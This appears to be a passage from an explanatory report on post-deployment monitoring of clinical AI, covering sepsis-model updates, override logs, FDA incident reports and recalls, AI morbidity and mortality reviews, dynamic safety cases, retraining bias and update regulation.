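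Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A warning could prompt those orders, and it would then be counted as correct. If the model correctly identified sepsis that doctors never treated, its warning would count as a false alarm. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but all four sites had already been using the old version's warnings. The study also did not measure whether the model saved lives.

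By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

### Override logs

If doctors suddenly start rejecting a system's advice, something has probably changed, but the override rate does not show what. The software may have got worse, the hospital may have hired new staff, or a new guideline may have made the advice out of date. The doctors may also have become better at spotting errors.

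A fall in the override rate, the share of recommendations that doctors reject, can look like an improvement even when doctors are following more wrong recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors reject 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, so the override rate is 15%. A year later, 200 of the 1,000 are wrong, but doctors have come to trust the system and reject only 80 of these, along with 40 right ones. The override rate has fallen to 12%, but doctors now follow 120 wrong recommendations a month, up from 40.

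A hospital can learn more by checking a sample of cases against later outcomes. The sample should include advice that doctors accepted, because there is no override when the doctor and the software make the same error. Grouping the logged overrides by type of patient also helps. If doctors kept refusing to send asthmatics home, for example, someone reviewing the log could find the asthma rule.

The override log should also separate advice that doctors rejected from advice they never read. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical triage tool that doctors ignore because it doesn't help them. The doctors don't report a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator learns of the problem. There seems to be little published evidence on how well override logs detect faults in clinical AI.

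### Incident reports and recalls

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two kinds of product, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. They write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their table gives 82% for the four most-reported product types.

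The reports classified 857 events as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. According to the reports, the device was not responsible for either death. One injury involved a heart analysis that was wrongly negative, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst.

None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 32% lacked a date. The database also does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A device may have many reports because it is dangerous, because it is widely used, or because its manufacturer reports conscientiously.

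The forms are better suited to reporting broken equipment than unexpected conclusions. If a system gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, this may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, something is wrong with the system, and no report about a single patient would reveal it. The FDA's reporting system also has no category for concept drift, so a pneumonia model that became unsafe when care changed might never be reported.

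Journalists have used the same database. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) counts at least 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the system's maker added AI, and later received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but the reports are unconfirmed, and the number of operations may have grown.

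For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers led by Tinglong Dai matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, TechTarget reports. In another study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically about 1.2 years after authorisation.

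These figures may leave out many corrections. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that Dai's study did not count software updates unless the maker had labelled them as recalls. If a company found a dangerous relation in its model and fixed it in a routine update, the recall count would not include that fix.

Such cases are harder still to find in other countries. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. To find AI devices, the researchers had to start from products they already knew and search for similar ones. Products may also have different names in different countries, and it is often unclear whether the evidence about one concerns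 the version now on sale.

### Morbidity and mortality meetings

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings to work out why an operation went wrong, without assigning blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar meetings for AI. Any staff member could report an error or a near miss. The hospital would save the input, the output and the model version, and a group including clinicians and computing specialists would review the case. Someone would then take responsibility for each correction and its deadline.

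The group would classify each case in four ways. In the table below, the first example comes from the proposal, and the second applies the scheme to a hypothetical asthmatic patient.

| | Methotrexate prescription | Asthmatic with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: what exposed the weakness | Incomplete records and a pill bottle that says "daily" | An asthmatic arrives with pneumonia |
| Mechanism: how the risk arose | The model trusts the bottle and misses a known danger | The model mistakes the effect of intensive care for low risk |
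| Clinical pathway: how it affected care | It recommends a dangerous refill | A doctor sends the patient home |
| Corrective action | An automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug, and a pharmacist's review | An edit to the asthma score, and a check of recent discharges |

People with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. In the other four examples, a language model recommended an antibiotic that interacts with a blood thinner, failed to calculate a child's dose, renewed a contraceptive pill for a woman with a past blood clot, and overlooked a patient's need for extra steroids around surgery.

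The researchers produced these examples by giving written cases to language models, so none of the events happened to a real patient. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Their agreement on five clear errors is therefore weak evidence of how well other hospitals could use the scheme on messier cases. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the scheme prospectively.

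Hospitals would also tend to review only cases in which staff realised that AI was involved. All five examples concern wrong outputs, and staff who discussed only wrong outputs at a review meeting would learn nothing about correct advice that doctors had rejected. A hospital could find some of this rejected advice by searching its override log for patients who later deteriorated.

### Safety cases that change with use

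A safety case depends on assumptions about the software and the people who use it. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written before release is inadequate for clinical AI, because doctors change how they work once they have the system. They propose a dynamic safety case, which the people responsible for the system would update with evidence from its use, including how much clinicians rely on it.

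For example, the safety case might assume that clinicians accept 40% of wrong and unexpected outputs. If reviews of real cases later showed that they accepted 60%, the manufacturer would have to raise its estimate of harm and decide whether the risk was still acceptable.

Published examples of anyone maintaining a safety case this way for a clinical AI are hard to find, though some manufacturers and hospitals may do so privately. The NHS standards require a hazard log that covers monitoring, so a British hospital would have somewhere to record the new evidence, but recording it there does not mean anyone has reconsidered the original argument.

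### Correcting the system

A hospital that discovers a dangerous pattern can restrict the system at once, for example by switching off its predictions for asthmatics. It can also withdraw the system altogether, though this causes problems if staff depend on it. Wong and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently, because the hospitals needed the warnings for patient care.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) explains how retraining on recent records can mislead the new model, because those records include the effects of the system's own advice. In the example of 1,000 patients, the 200 flagged patients had a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, but only 10% deteriorated once doctors acted on the warnings. A model trained on the later records would estimate their risk at 10%. If the hospital sends warnings only above 20%, the new model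 would no longer flag these patients. If they then went untreated, 80 of them would deteriorate instead of 20.

The next retraining would then make these patients look high-risk again. The hospital could alternate between protecting and neglecting them, even though each model fitted the latest records. This is the same as the asthma problem, except that here the model prompted the care that made the patients look low-risk.

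Ansari and colleagues warn that trying to solve this problem by adding the treatment to the model as another feature can make it worse. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk when the treatment has lowered the actual risk.

A fix that improves a model can also create a new gap. The second Epic model was more accurate than the first, but Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, a restriction the original model did not have. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score from the new version. A doctor reassured by the absence of a warning could be badly misled.

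#### Retesting after a change

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control has introduced new hazards. For a retrained model, comparing overall scores is not enough, because the new version can make new mistakes while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each give wrong answers for 100 of the same 1,000 patients, but only 40 patients get a wrong answer from both. The new version has corrected 60 mistakes and made 60 new ones, so for a yes-or-no question the two versions give different answers for 120 patients.

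Developers can run the old and new versions on the same patients and ask clinicians to examine the cases where the answers differ. They should also repeat the subgroup and stress tests, and test the new version on every past incident to check that old faults have not returned. A hospital can then run the new version in a silent trial before switching over, or keep the old one running silently afterwards, as four health systems did with Epic's original model.

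#### Rules on updates and monitoring

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on some changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without applying again each time. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes these predetermined change control plans, which set out the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make and how it will retrain and update the model.

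The retesting a product needs therefore depends partly on its plan. The retrained model in the example above would stop warning doctors about the patients most in need of treatment, yet it could be approved under a plan that required only a good AUC on recent records. A better plan would also require a comparison with the previous version and a check of how treatment had affected the new data. If a manufacturer discovers an unforeseen fault, the correction may fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

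European Union law requires manufacturers to monitor their medical devices after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. In June 2025, Great Britain introduced stronger monitoring rules with the same usual deadline. The EU's AI Act is due to add monitoring duties for high-risk medical devices in August 2028.

The EU is also building EUDAMED, a shared database with a section for incidents. When Ong and colleagues checked in May 2025, that section was not yet available, and each member country kept its own records. A fault that harmed one patient in each of several countries could therefore look like isolated events.
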